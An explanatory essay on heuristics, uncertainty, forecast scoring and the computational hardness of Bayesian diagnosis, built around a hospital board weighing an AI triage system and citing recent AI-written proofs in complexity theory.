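# Heuristics and fallible judgement in decisions by and about AI

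## What heuristics, uncertainty and verification mean

A heuristic is a procedure that ignores some information or possibilities and is not guaranteed, in general, to find the best answer. Doctors, investors and computer programs all use heuristics, usually because finding the best answer would take too long or require knowledge that nobody has. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about when heuristics are sensible and when they cause errors. AI systems have widened the argument because people now ask them for advice that neither the person nor the system can check before someone has to act.

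Suppose a hospital board must decide by Friday whether to let an AI system read patients' notes and rank who should be treated first in the emergency department. The board has the supplier's figures from other hospitals, the results of a short trial on one ward and a letter from nurses who distrust the system. It cannot test every consequence. Nobody knows how the system would handle a disease that does not exist yet, or whether junior doctors would lose the skill of spotting a very sick patient once a machine does it for them. Postponing the vote is also a decision, because it keeps the current way of ranking patients, including its mistakes.

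The case raises two questions. The first is whether the system can do better than rules of thumb, or whether it relies on more elaborate rules of thumb of its own. The second is what the board should do, given that its judgement of the system may be wrong.

### Heuristic, judgement, verification

A triage nurse who sees everyone with chest pain first is using a heuristic. The rule ignores age, history and most of the chart, and it sometimes puts a patient with a pulled muscle ahead of one with a burst appendix. Sorting the same patients by time of arrival is not a heuristic, because a correct sorting procedure always gives the correct order. A heuristic doesn't have to be simple, so even a program with billions of parameters is one if nothing guarantees that its answer is the best.

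Judgement means reaching a conclusion by weighing considerations when no agreed procedure settles the matter. The education non-profit Character Lab places it between fact and opinion: nobody knows the correct answer, but it is reasonable to expect that one exists and that qualified people will not disagree about it too widely. Which of two patients will get worse first fits this description well. Whether the hospital should adopt the system fits less well, since board members may also disagree about what they want from an emergency department. Character Lab, drawing on Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, divides errors of judgement into bias and noise. Bias is an error that everyone makes in the same direction, as when every nurse underrates stomach pain in elderly patients. Noise occurs when two nurses rank the same chart differently, or one nurse ranks it differently on Monday and on Thursday.

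Verification means confirming that an answer is right with a check that does not depend on the judgement that produced it. A doctor who suspects a heart attack can verify the suspicion with a blood test, but not by rereading the same chart. Similarly, asking an AI system whether it is sure does not verify its answer.

### Risk, ambiguity and uncertainty

In everyday speech, "uncertain" covers anything a person does not know. Decision theorists distinguish between kinds of uncertainty, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) applies this distinction to advice from AI systems.

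Under risk, the decision maker knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as when a doctor tosses a coin to decide which of two patients with an equal claim gets the last free bed. Under ambiguity, the probabilities are unknown but obtainable. For example, the hospital may not know how often the AI system would rank a heart attack too low there, but an audit of past records could supply a good estimate. Under uncertainty, in the strict sense, some outcomes or their probabilities are neither known nor obtainable. Nobody can know how ten years of working beside the system will affect the staff's skills, because no audit would reveal it and some of the effects may be ones that nobody has thought of. In practice, the distinction between ambiguity and uncertainty also depends on the deadline, because a board that votes on Friday cannot use an audit that takes three months.

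A related distinction, between small and large worlds, goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954). A small world is a decision problem whose possibilities a person can list in advance. In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and can break a sixth into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The sixth egg is either good or rotten, so the three acts and two states of the world give six consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs wasted. If the cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage doubles the number of states to four. Once the cook has assigned probabilities to the states and values to the consequences, the best act is the one with the highest expected value.

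Savage did not think that people could live this way. The method follows the proverb "Look before you leap", and taken to its limit it would require a person to choose, now, one detailed policy for their whole life in light of every possible state of the world. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" because the task is so far beyond human powers, and added that even planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way is too much. People instead apply the method to a piece of the world small enough for it to work, and leave other decisions until they arise. Savage could offer no sharp rule for choosing the piece. He thought it was probably a matter of judgement and experience, though one on which people largely agree in practice.

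That admission matters for the board. A consultant could make a table with "approve" and "reject" as rows and "system accurate" and "system inaccurate" as columns, fill in the numbers and read off an answer. The arithmetic would be sound, but most of the work would have gone into choosing these four boxes, and that choice would not have been made by calculation.

The economist Ken Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, adds a second limit. Savage's rules require a person's choices to be consistent with one another, but don't require the probabilities behind them to be accurate. A board member could hold consistent beliefs about the AI system and still be badly wrong about it. Savage thought consistency was still useful because people could test their gut feelings against imagined future evidence and revise them where the answers clashed. But in a large world, people cannot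 imagine the evidence in advance. Binmore gives the example of Newton, whom nobody would blame for not considering that a photon might be in two places at once. He also rejects the reply that experts should use more computing power, because large worlds exhaust whatever capacity people have.

Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, since its rules fix every possibility, while Savage used chess as an example of something too big to plan through. They can both be right, because the rules of chess determine every possible game, but no player can work through them all. The hospital board faces this computational obstacle and a second one, which is that it cannot list all the possibilities.

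### Two traditions

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon noted that the textbook account of rationality requires people to value every possible outcome, rank all the outcomes consistently and attach a probability to each, with no room for unanticipated consequences. He saw no evidence that people do this, or can, in choices of any complexity. His alternative begins with an aspiration level, which separates good enough from not good enough. Someone selling a house might set it at $15,000 and take the first offer that reaches it. Simon argued that accepting $16,000 can be rational even though $25,000 would be better, partly because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. He later named this method satisficing, and it can save a great deal of work. In two chess positions he tried, sixteen further moves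 allowed about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but a search for a clearly winning line needed to examine fewer than 100. The method does not guarantee that a good-enough option exists, or that there is only one. The wider programme is called bounded rationality, and it treats heuristics as what a sensible reasoner with limited time and knowledge would use.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, examines the mistakes that heuristics cause. It accepts that heuristics are generally useful, and compares them to judging distance by how sharp an object looks, which works on most days but fails in haze, when everything seems farther away than it is. The best-known heuristic it describes is representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a type. In one experiment, participants read short personality sketches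 and heard that the subjects came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Other participants heard that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By the rules of probability, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been more than five times higher for the participants who heard there were 70 engineers, but both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers. Even when a sketch contained no useful information, both sets said there was a 50% chance that it described an engineer. The paper's other two heuristics are availability, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and anchoring, which means starting from a number that happens to be at hand and adjusting it.

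In another of their problems, students judged which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15, would record more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of the 95 students, 53 said the numbers would be about the same, and the rest split evenly between the two hospitals. The right answer is the small hospital, with roughly 55 such days against 25, because small samples tend to stray further from the average. A short trial on one ward also gives the board a small sample, so a strikingly good month there is weaker evidence than it seems.

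The two traditions disagree less about the facts than about the standard for judging decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* distinguishes three kinds of theory that are easy to confuse. A descriptive theory covers what people actually do, a normative theory gives the standard for evaluating it, and a prescriptive theory recommends what particular people should do given their limits. In arithmetic, the formal axioms are the normative standard, but reciting them is a poor way to teach a child to add. Tversky and Kahneman compared people's judgements with the laws of probability, using problems where those laws give a right answer. Simon wanted advice for people who cannot carry out the ideal calculation. An experiment about a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers is a small world, so it can show that a heuristic misled people there, but it takes separate evidence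 to show that the same heuristic misleads them in a large world.

### Three ways to assess a judgement

The most direct way to verify a judgement is to check the answer. The board could sometimes check the AI system this way, for instance by comparing a suspected fracture with the X-ray. The system's priorities are harder to check. If it puts a patient first, and that patient gets prompt treatment and recovers, nobody can observe what would have happened if the patient had been at the back of the queue.

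When single answers are hard to check, a track record may still be available. Suppose the system gives each patient a probability of needing intensive care within two days. The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the system is judged by its average over many forecasts. Always forecasting 50% gives an average of 0.25, whatever happens.

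The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a measure that would give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they believed. Squaring the error achieves this. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70%, and says so, can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Rounding up to 100% for effect raises the expected score to 0.30, since each of the three misses in ten now scores a full point. In general, if the forecaster believes q and states p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are exactly double those given here.

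Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. The forecasting researcher Stephan Kolassa gives a worked example with 64 forecasts:

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

The 75% forecasts are exactly right and the 50% forecasts nearly so. The larger errors are at the extremes, where two of the eight events that the forecaster had called impossible happened. The average Brier score is 0.199. Good calibration alone would not be enough. Thirty of the 64 events happened, so a forecaster who said 47% every time would have been almost perfectly calibrated but would have had a worse score of 0.249. Similarly, a triage system that gave every patient the hospital's average risk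 would be well calibrated but could not rank patients by risk. Brier argued that the most useful rain forecasts are generally those near 0% or 100%, provided that they are right.

One bad outcome does not show that a judgement was bad, because events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. Assessing a forecaster takes a record of many cases. Even if a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 90% chance each, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will fail to happen. A forecast of 100% is the exception, because a single failure refutes it. A board's judgement is harder to assess than that of an AI system that makes thousands of forecasts a year, because the board may vote on a given kind of question only once in a decade, too seldom for anyone to score its record.

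The remaining option is to inspect the method. Benk and Sokol describe a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool correctly identifies the left path as the shorter one and recommends it. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. Neither the correct advice nor the bad outcome establishes whether the hiker decided well. That depends on whether the shortest path was the right thing to look for in a storm, and whether waiting, turning back or calling a more experienced hiker was worth considering. The same questions apply to the board. It is choosing how the hospital will decide which patient goes first, and a careful inspection would cover which alternatives the board compared and what it was trying to achieve.

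Benk and Sokol concede that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success, however sound the process was. Inspecting the method is also difficult, because the inspector has to judge whether the board considered the right things and may have the same blind spots as the board. If nobody involved has thought of a way the system could fail, the inspector will probably not notice that it is missing from the list.

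## Why the best answer usually cannot be computed

Suppose a doctor has a list of 100 conditions, and a patient may have any combination of them. A complete diagnosis gives a yes or a no for each condition, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible diagnoses, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 40,000 years. Better hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times faster would still need about 40 years, and adding ten conditions to the list would raise that to about 41,000.

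A large number of possible answers does not by itself prove that every reasoner, human or machine, must use heuristics, though arguments for that claim usually start with sums like this. A hundred patients can queue in more than 10¹⁵⁷ orders, yet a hospital computer can sort them by arrival time in an instant, without checking most of those orders.

NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes two algebra calculations that show the contrast more clearly. For a two-by-two table of numbers, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, and for a 13-by-13 table each sum has more than six billion terms. Mathematicians have a shortcut for the determinant that avoids writing out the terms, but they never found one for the permanent. A huge number of possibilities is an obstacle only where no shortcut exists, so the argument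 is incomplete without some reason to think diagnosis is like the permanent.

### Finding the most probable explanation

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij study a general form of the doctor's task in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. The input is a set of hypotheses, a set of observations and a description of how their probabilities depend on one another. The output labels each hypothesis "true" or "false", choosing the combination of labels that is most probable given the observations. This combination is called the most probable explanation.

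The description is often a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences, plus a table of probabilities for each variable. *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) uses a small fictitious example. Cancer that has spread (a 20% chance) and Paget's disease, a bone disorder (10%), can each raise blood calcium, and the cancer can also cause a brain tumour. If a patient has both a tumour and raised calcium, the doctor multiplies four numbers for each explanation: the chance of having or not having the cancer, the same for Paget's disease, the chance of a tumour in that case and the chance of raised calcium in that case.

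| Explanation | Product | Probability given the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer only | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0288 | 68% |
| Neither disease | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0072 | 17% |
| Both diseases | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.0038 | 9% |
| Paget's disease only | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.0028 | 7% |

Two hypotheses give four rows, but a hundred would give 1.27 × 10³⁰. The question is whether an algorithm can find the top row without checking all the others.

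Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as the square or the cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. The class NP contains those where a computer can efficiently confirm a yes answer when given a short piece of evidence. Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) gives the example of a sudoku, which can take a long time to fill in but only seconds to check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield an efficient algorithm for every problem in NP. Nobody has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

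In 1990 Cooper proved that computing exact probabilities in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. The proof encodes a logic puzzle, called satisfiability, as a network. The puzzle is a long list of conditions on switches that can be on or off, and the task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. In the network, a fair coin sets each switch, and a final variable is true exactly when every condition holds. The probability that this variable is true is the number of settings that work divided by the number of all settings. Computing that probability would solve the puzzle, and so would just finding out whether it is zero. Kwisthout (2016), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, points out that this also rules out an efficient algorithm that always gets within, say, a factor of two of the true probability.

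Approximating the answer to within a fixed margin of error is also hard once there is evidence to take into account. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below any fixed limit smaller than 0.5. A program that always prints "50%" is never wrong by more than 0.5, even though it does no calculation. The result holds even with only one piece of evidence and at most three arrows into any variable.

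These two results concern the probability of a given hypothesis. Shimony showed in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that finding the most probable explanation is also hard, even when the description of the network grows only in proportion to the number of variables, so the difficulty doesn't come from the amount of data. In 1998 Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved that it is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest.

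Settling for a good-enough answer does not help in general either. Simon's house seller saved effort by taking the first offer above a set price, and a doctor could similarly accept any explanation with at least a 10% chance of being right. But Kwisthout and colleagues note that finding an explanation that reaches a given probability is also NP-hard, whatever threshold between 0 and 1 the doctor picks. So although satisficing saves a great deal of work on many problems, it is not guaranteed to save work here.

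### Approximation is no cure, but structure can be

Cognitive scientists who model thinking as Bayesian inference knew about some of these results. They usually replied that the brain only approximates the ideal calculation, so the calculation's difficulty doesn't matter. Kwisthout and colleagues agree that brains probably use all sorts of quick and inexact methods, but they object that a method isn't fast just because it is inexact, since the approximate versions of the problem are NP-hard too.

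This can seem odd to a programmer whose approximate method runs quickly and gives good answers. According to Kwisthout and colleagues, such methods do well only on the inputs for which the problem was already tractable.

A program can use sampling to estimate how common cancer is, by simulating 10,000 patients from a network and counting how many have it. The estimate will be within about one percentage point of the true figure 95% of the time, however large the network is. The simplest way to estimate the chance of cancer given certain symptoms is to discard every simulated patient who lacks those symptoms. If one patient in ten has them, about 1,000 remain, but if only one in a million does, the program must simulate about a million patients to get a single useful one. The method therefore works badly for very rare combinations of symptoms, which may be the ones where the doctor most wants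 help.

If the variables form small groups with few links between them, an exact algorithm can avoid checking every combination by working through one group at a time and carrying forward only what the next group needs. Treewidth measures how far this is possible, and is roughly one less than the number of variables in the largest group that the algorithm has to handle at once. A network with no loops in its links can have a treewidth of 1, and Kwisthout's brain tumour network has a treewidth of 2, so no group has to contain more than three variables. With 100 yes-or-no variables and a treewidth of 2, the algorithm handles about 100 groups with eight combinations each, or about 800 combinations instead of 10³⁰. The answer is still exact, so a doctor whose problem has this structure doesn't need a heuristic.

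Some other restrictions also help. The problem becomes tractable when one explanation is much more probable than the rest. For example, an observer will generally find it hard to infer a person's goals from their actions if the person is pursuing many at once, unless one combination of goals is much more probable than the others. Keeping all probabilities in the network well away from zero makes it possible to approximate the probability of a single hypothesis efficiently. But Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that, even with this restriction, the best overall explanation remains NP-hard to find or approximate.

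Kwisthout (2015) reported a theorem that low treewidth is necessary as well as helpful for efficient computation, at least for networks with arbitrary probabilities. The theorem assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that satisfiability takes exponentially long in the worst case. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved that hypothesis (AFP, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n) for n switches, which grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any fixed power of n. Without the hypothesis, there may be tangled networks that an efficient algorithm can handle. The NP-hardness results still stand because they never relied on it.

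That same month OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method is NP-hard. The conjecture concerns long lists of simple equations, each fixing the difference between two unknowns. Even when some solution satisfies 99% of the equations, it is NP-hard to find one that satisfies 1%.

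### Hard in the worst case, if P ≠ NP

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It rules out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every network, but the networks that doctors actually meet may still be easy, so the theorems do not show that a particular patient's diagnosis is infeasible to compute. Satisfiability is the textbook NP-hard problem, yet it is "solved all the time in practice", according to the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*. Engineers use programs that solve it to check their designs for faults.

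They also imply intractability only if P and NP are different, which was still an open question in December 2026, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) explains. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described the obstacle in June on the blog Computational Complexity (2026). A proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every possible efficient algorithm, including absurd ones that look for the answer in apparently unrelated properties of the input. Fortnow thought that researchers did not yet have even a viable approach. Aaronson was more hopeful in November, after the run of AI results. He felt for the first time that a proof might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

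A proof that P equals NP would remove the theoretical basis for heuristics, but it might not change what doctors do. Axios points out that such a proof need not supply an algorithm fast enough to use. In complexity theory, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient, but with 100 hypotheses it would take 10²⁰⁰ steps, far more than checking all 10³⁰ combinations one by one.

### What a trained network does instead

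Developers do most of a neural network's computing in advance, by training it, and the trained network does not search through the combinations. During training, a program adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, over a very large number of examples until its outputs fit those examples well, which can take months on thousands of chips. The trained network then turns a patient's chart into an estimate with a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a difficult case takes about as long as a routine one.

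The idea of calculating in advance is much older than computers. The philosopher Dennett's 1986 lecture *The Moral First Aid Manual* discusses John Stuart Mill's answer to critics who complained that nobody has time to work out the consequences of an action before acting. Mill replied that sailors don't calculate the *Nautical Almanac* at sea either, but set out with its tables of the sun, moon and stars already calculated.

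Comparing a trained network to an almanac helps only up to a point. Astronomers can fill in an almanac for every second of the coming year because the heavens move regularly. A medical almanac covering every combination of 100 symptoms would need about 10³⁰ lines. Training covers a tiny fraction of these, and for the rest the network relies on patterns in its training examples that may not hold. The results can be excellent when new patients resemble those in the examples, but this is not assured for a patient with a new disease or at a hospital where doctors write their notes differently, even though the network answers just as quickly.

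A trained network is a heuristic that is extremely expensive to build. Kwisthout and colleagues don't discuss such networks, but they argue that a method that is always fast should be expected to do well only on some inputs, and this seems to apply here too. Current AI systems can spend more computation on a hard question by writing out a long chain of reasoning or comparing many attempts. This helps on many questions, but even a million attempts is a tiny fraction of 10³⁰.

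### Deadlines and endless consequences

Dennett argues for heuristics by imagining a philosophy department that must award a twelve-year fellowship to the most promising graduate student in the country. It receives 250,000 applications, each with a lengthy dossier. This is an easy problem by the standards of complexity theory, because the work grows only in proportion to the number of dossiers. But at an hour per dossier, one person would need about 125 years of full-time reading, and hiring enough extra readers would bankrupt the fund.

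When Dennett put the problem to colleagues, they tended to propose much the same plan. The department makes a first cut with crude but quick criteria, such as grades or even the weight of the dossier. It then holds a lottery to reduce the remaining candidates to 50 or 100, and a committee reads their dossiers carefully and votes. This plan will almost certainly miss the best candidate, and several losers could probably convince a jury that they were better than the winner. Dennett thinks the department might still be right to feel that it could not have decided better at the time. He finds the same pattern in the meeting where the department settles on the plan, since the chair cannot call on everybody, and in the thinking of a member deciding whether to speak up.

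The example is out of date in one respect, because an AI system could now read 250,000 dossiers before most deadlines, and the department could skip the lottery. Reading time was short in 1986 because people had to do the reading, and more computing power can relieve that shortage. The department would still have to decide what counts as promise.

More computing power helps less with Dennett's other worry, that consequences never end. A chess program cannot search to the end of most games, so it looks some way ahead and scores the positions it reaches with rules of thumb. A capture that looks good five moves ahead can look disastrous at seven. Programmers reduce this problem by having the program search a little past any exchange of pieces, until the board is quiet. Each position has a true value for the rules of thumb to estimate, because checkmate ends the game and the value of every earlier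 position follows from working backwards. Life has no such endpoint, and a quiet period doesn't show that the consequences of a decision are over.

Dennett asks whether planners who had foreseen the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a possible result of some decision should have counted it as a benefit or a cost. Years after the accident, he thought nobody could tell. It frightened people and ruined a reactor, but it also led to stricter safety rules, and it is debatable whether the later retreat from nuclear power did good or harm. He also cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who showed that Garrett Hardin and Peter Singer reached opposite conclusions about famine relief from the same information, though both were committed to producing the best consequences.

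Planners could, however, in principle give an accident an expected value without knowing how its effects will eventually turn out, just as an insurer can price a policy without knowing which houses will burn down. But they would have to stop tracing the effects at some point, and the calculation doesn't determine where. Savage's cook could list all six consequences of breaking an egg only because the example leaves out everything that happens after the meal.

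Something other than calculation therefore has to end the deliberation. Dennett calls the rules that do this conversation-stoppers. His examples include "But that would be murder" and "But that would be to break a promise." Such rules have to sound reasonable enough that sensible colleagues accept them and move on. No rule would survive endless questioning, since anyone can ask for the justification of a justification. Dennett claims only that having rules works somewhat, whereas having none doesn't work at all. He also insists that people should be able to re-examine any particular rule later. A hospital board could use "we don't try this on patients until one ward has tested it" to end its own deliberation.

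Deliberation can do harm even when there is time for it. Dennett borrows a puzzle from Douglas Hofstadter in which twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person presses, those who held back get nothing. Holding back pays better on average only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others hold back too. If they decide independently, each of them must be at least 89% likely to do so. Once people start to wonder whether the others are wondering, their confidence can easily fall below that, and a group of quick, subtle thinkers may do worse than a group that holds back because it seems obvious and never thinks to doubt it.

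### When a check can settle the matter

Most of these difficulties arise when nobody can confirm the answer. If there is a reliable check, people can use any heuristic to find an answer, because they don't have to trust the heuristic.

In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a route through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Eurasia Review recounts how researchers then proved that it was the shortest. By June they had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long, or less than a hundredth of one percent. They completed the proof in May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of work on a single computer. A driver who had to leave in June 2003 could already have known that looking for a better route was hardly worth the trouble, even though no one had yet proved that this one was the best.

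Mathematical proofs suit this division of labour especially well. An AI model can propose steps by any method, and a separate program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from the ones before. OpenAI's model refuted the exponential time hypothesis on 16 October 2026, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the refutation the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

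On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which settle the old question about the permanent. Any method that computes the permanent using only additions and multiplications needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so the shortcut that mathematicians had failed to find does not exist. Root.cz reports that both companies published versions for Lean and that Anthropic's also passed three independently written checkers. People can therefore accept the theorem without relying on the models' judgement.

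People still have to read the theorem's formal statement, because Lean establishes only that it follows from its assumptions. NDTV notes that this doesn't show that the statement captures everything in the accompanying paper. The result also leaves P versus NP open, as Fortnow explained the day after the announcement. For the Swedish map, VP ≠ VNP concerns how hard it is to compute an enormous expression that encodes every possible tour, whereas a dispatcher only wants to know whether one short enough tour exists.

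Fortnow's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes the situation that AI is creating as "Optiland", a place where people enjoy most of the practical benefits that P = NP would bring while their secret codes stay secure. Hard problems remain hard in the worst case, but heuristics solve more and more of the cases that people care about. The hospital board would gain less from this than a mathematician would. It could get a checkable proof that a staff rota meets every legal limit on working hours, but not that the hospital should let an AI system rank its patients, because no checker can test that decision against consequences and aims that nobody has fully written down.

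### In what sense reasoners must use heuristics

Some questions can be answered without heuristics. A computer can get an exactly right answer when it sorts a queue or finds the most probable explanation in a network of small, loosely linked groups. Even when a computer uses a heuristic to search for an answer, a proof that the answer is correct can remove the need to trust the heuristic.

For whole classes of problems, the best answer probably cannot be computed efficiently. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method finds the most probable explanation in every Bayesian network, and neither better programming nor a faster machine will change that. But this would rule out only a method that works efficiently for every network, and it doesn't show that the most probable diagnosis for a particular patient is hard to compute.

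The version of the argument that needs no unproved mathematics is about deadlines. When a decision's consequences continue indefinitely, anyone who must decide by a deadline has to leave some of them out, and can't first show that they stopped at the best point. This applies to the hospital board and would apply to any AI system that advised it. Faster computers only let them consider more consequences before they stop.

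The need for heuristics does not make any particular heuristic a good one. Dennett warns of the Panglossian slide, named after Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who believed that he lived in the best of all possible worlds. People first claim that their procedure is the best possible, then retreat to saying that it was the best they could find within their limits. But those limits do not excuse every shortcut, and although the department had to make some kind of first cut, it did not have to do so by weighing the dossiers.

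## When a simple rule predicts better than a complex model

Once outcomes are known, people can compare a heuristic's predictions with what happened and with a more elaborate method's predictions. Dennett's philosophy department, for example, could find out twelve years after the vote whether the heaviest dossiers had come from the best philosophers. Crude rules have often done well in such comparisons. *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) reports that Green and Armstrong gathered 97 comparisons from the forecasting literature and found that the complex models' errors were 27% larger on average.

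### Bias and variance

A hospital could ask two analysts to predict how many patients will arrive next Monday evening. The first fits a flexible model to last year's records, with adjustable weights for the weather, school holidays, football matches and many other factors. The second uses the average for all evenings, although Monday evenings average two more patients than that.

Now imagine that both analysts repeat the exercise with many different years of records from a hospital that never changes. A method's bias is the gap between its average prediction and the true average for Mondays. Its variance measures how much its predictions scatter around their own average from one set of records to the next. Arrivals also vary between Mondays for reasons that no method can foresee, which statisticians call irreducible noise. These add up:

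expected squared error = bias² + variance + irreducible noise

The formula comes from splitting each error into the method's average error, a chance error from which records the analyst had, and a chance error from that particular Monday. The two chance errors average zero and are unrelated to each other, so the cross terms disappear when the analyst squares the total and averages it.

Say the flexible model has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9, while the crude rule has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the flexible model's expected error is 9 and the crude rule's is 2² + 1 = 5. The crude rule wins even though it is wrong on average and the flexible model isn't. The flexible model loses because some of its weights reflect coincidences in one year's records, such as a few rainy evenings that happened to be quiet. This is overfitting, and more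 data reduce it. If variance falls in proportion to the amount of data, the ranking changes once the analysts have more than twice as many records:

| Amount of data | Flexible model | Crude rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 + 9 = 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Twice as much | 0 + 4.5 = 4.5 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 |
| Four times as much | 0 + 2.25 = 2.25 | 4 + 0.25 = 4.25 |

All this assumes that conditions at the hospital stay the same. If a neighbouring emergency department closes, both methods will predict too few patients, and adding more old records won't fix that.

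### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, tested a rule called take-the-best on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. It works as follows:

1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess.
2. If you recognise both, think of the most reliable cue, such as whether a city is the national capital.
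3. If one city has the feature and you don't know the other to have it, choose the first city and stop.
4. Otherwise move on to the next most reliable cue. If you run out of cues, guess.

A cue's reliability, or validity, is how often it correctly picks the larger city when it separates the two. The national capital cue is always right but separates only 2% of the pairs, while having a football team in the top division is right 87% of the time and separates 30%. Once a cue decides between two cities, cues further down the list can't reverse the choice. For example, if only one city has a team, it doesn't matter that the other has a university.

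The test covered all 3,403 pairs of Germany's 83 largest cities, using nine cues and simulated people whose knowledge of the cities ranged from none to complete. The alternatives to take-the-best included tallying, which counts the points in favour of each city, and multiple regression, which gives each cue a weight that allows for its overlap with the others. Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time, regression 65.7% and tallying 65.6%. Take-the-best looked up about six pieces of information per question, while the alternatives used all 20.

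This tie is not evidence about overfitting, because Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the regression weights from the populations of the same cities that appeared in the quiz. Researchers usually fit a regression to one half of the data and test it on the other half. Using the same cities favoured regression, which makes the tie more impressive. Take-the-best also had an advantage, because the simulated people knew the right order for the cues, but this helped little on average. A variant that tries the cues in random order still got 64.7%.

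Recognition mattered more. In a pilot study of 26 Chicago students, when a student recognised only one of two cities, it was the larger one about 80% of the time, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein gave their simulated people the same advantage. Someone who recognises half the cities and knows nothing else can use recognition on about half the pairs and must guess on the rest, so they should score 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. Two other linear methods scored only about 62% because they sometimes chose an unrecognised city over a recognised one. When the experimenters prevented this, the gap disappeared. Much of the rule's success therefore depended on an environment in which people tend to have heard of big cities.

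In some environments, take-the-best always agrees with a weighted sum. If four cues deserve weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the later cues can't outweigh an earlier one, because each weight is larger than the sum of those after it. With weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together outweigh the first, so stopping at the first cue can give the wrong answer.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

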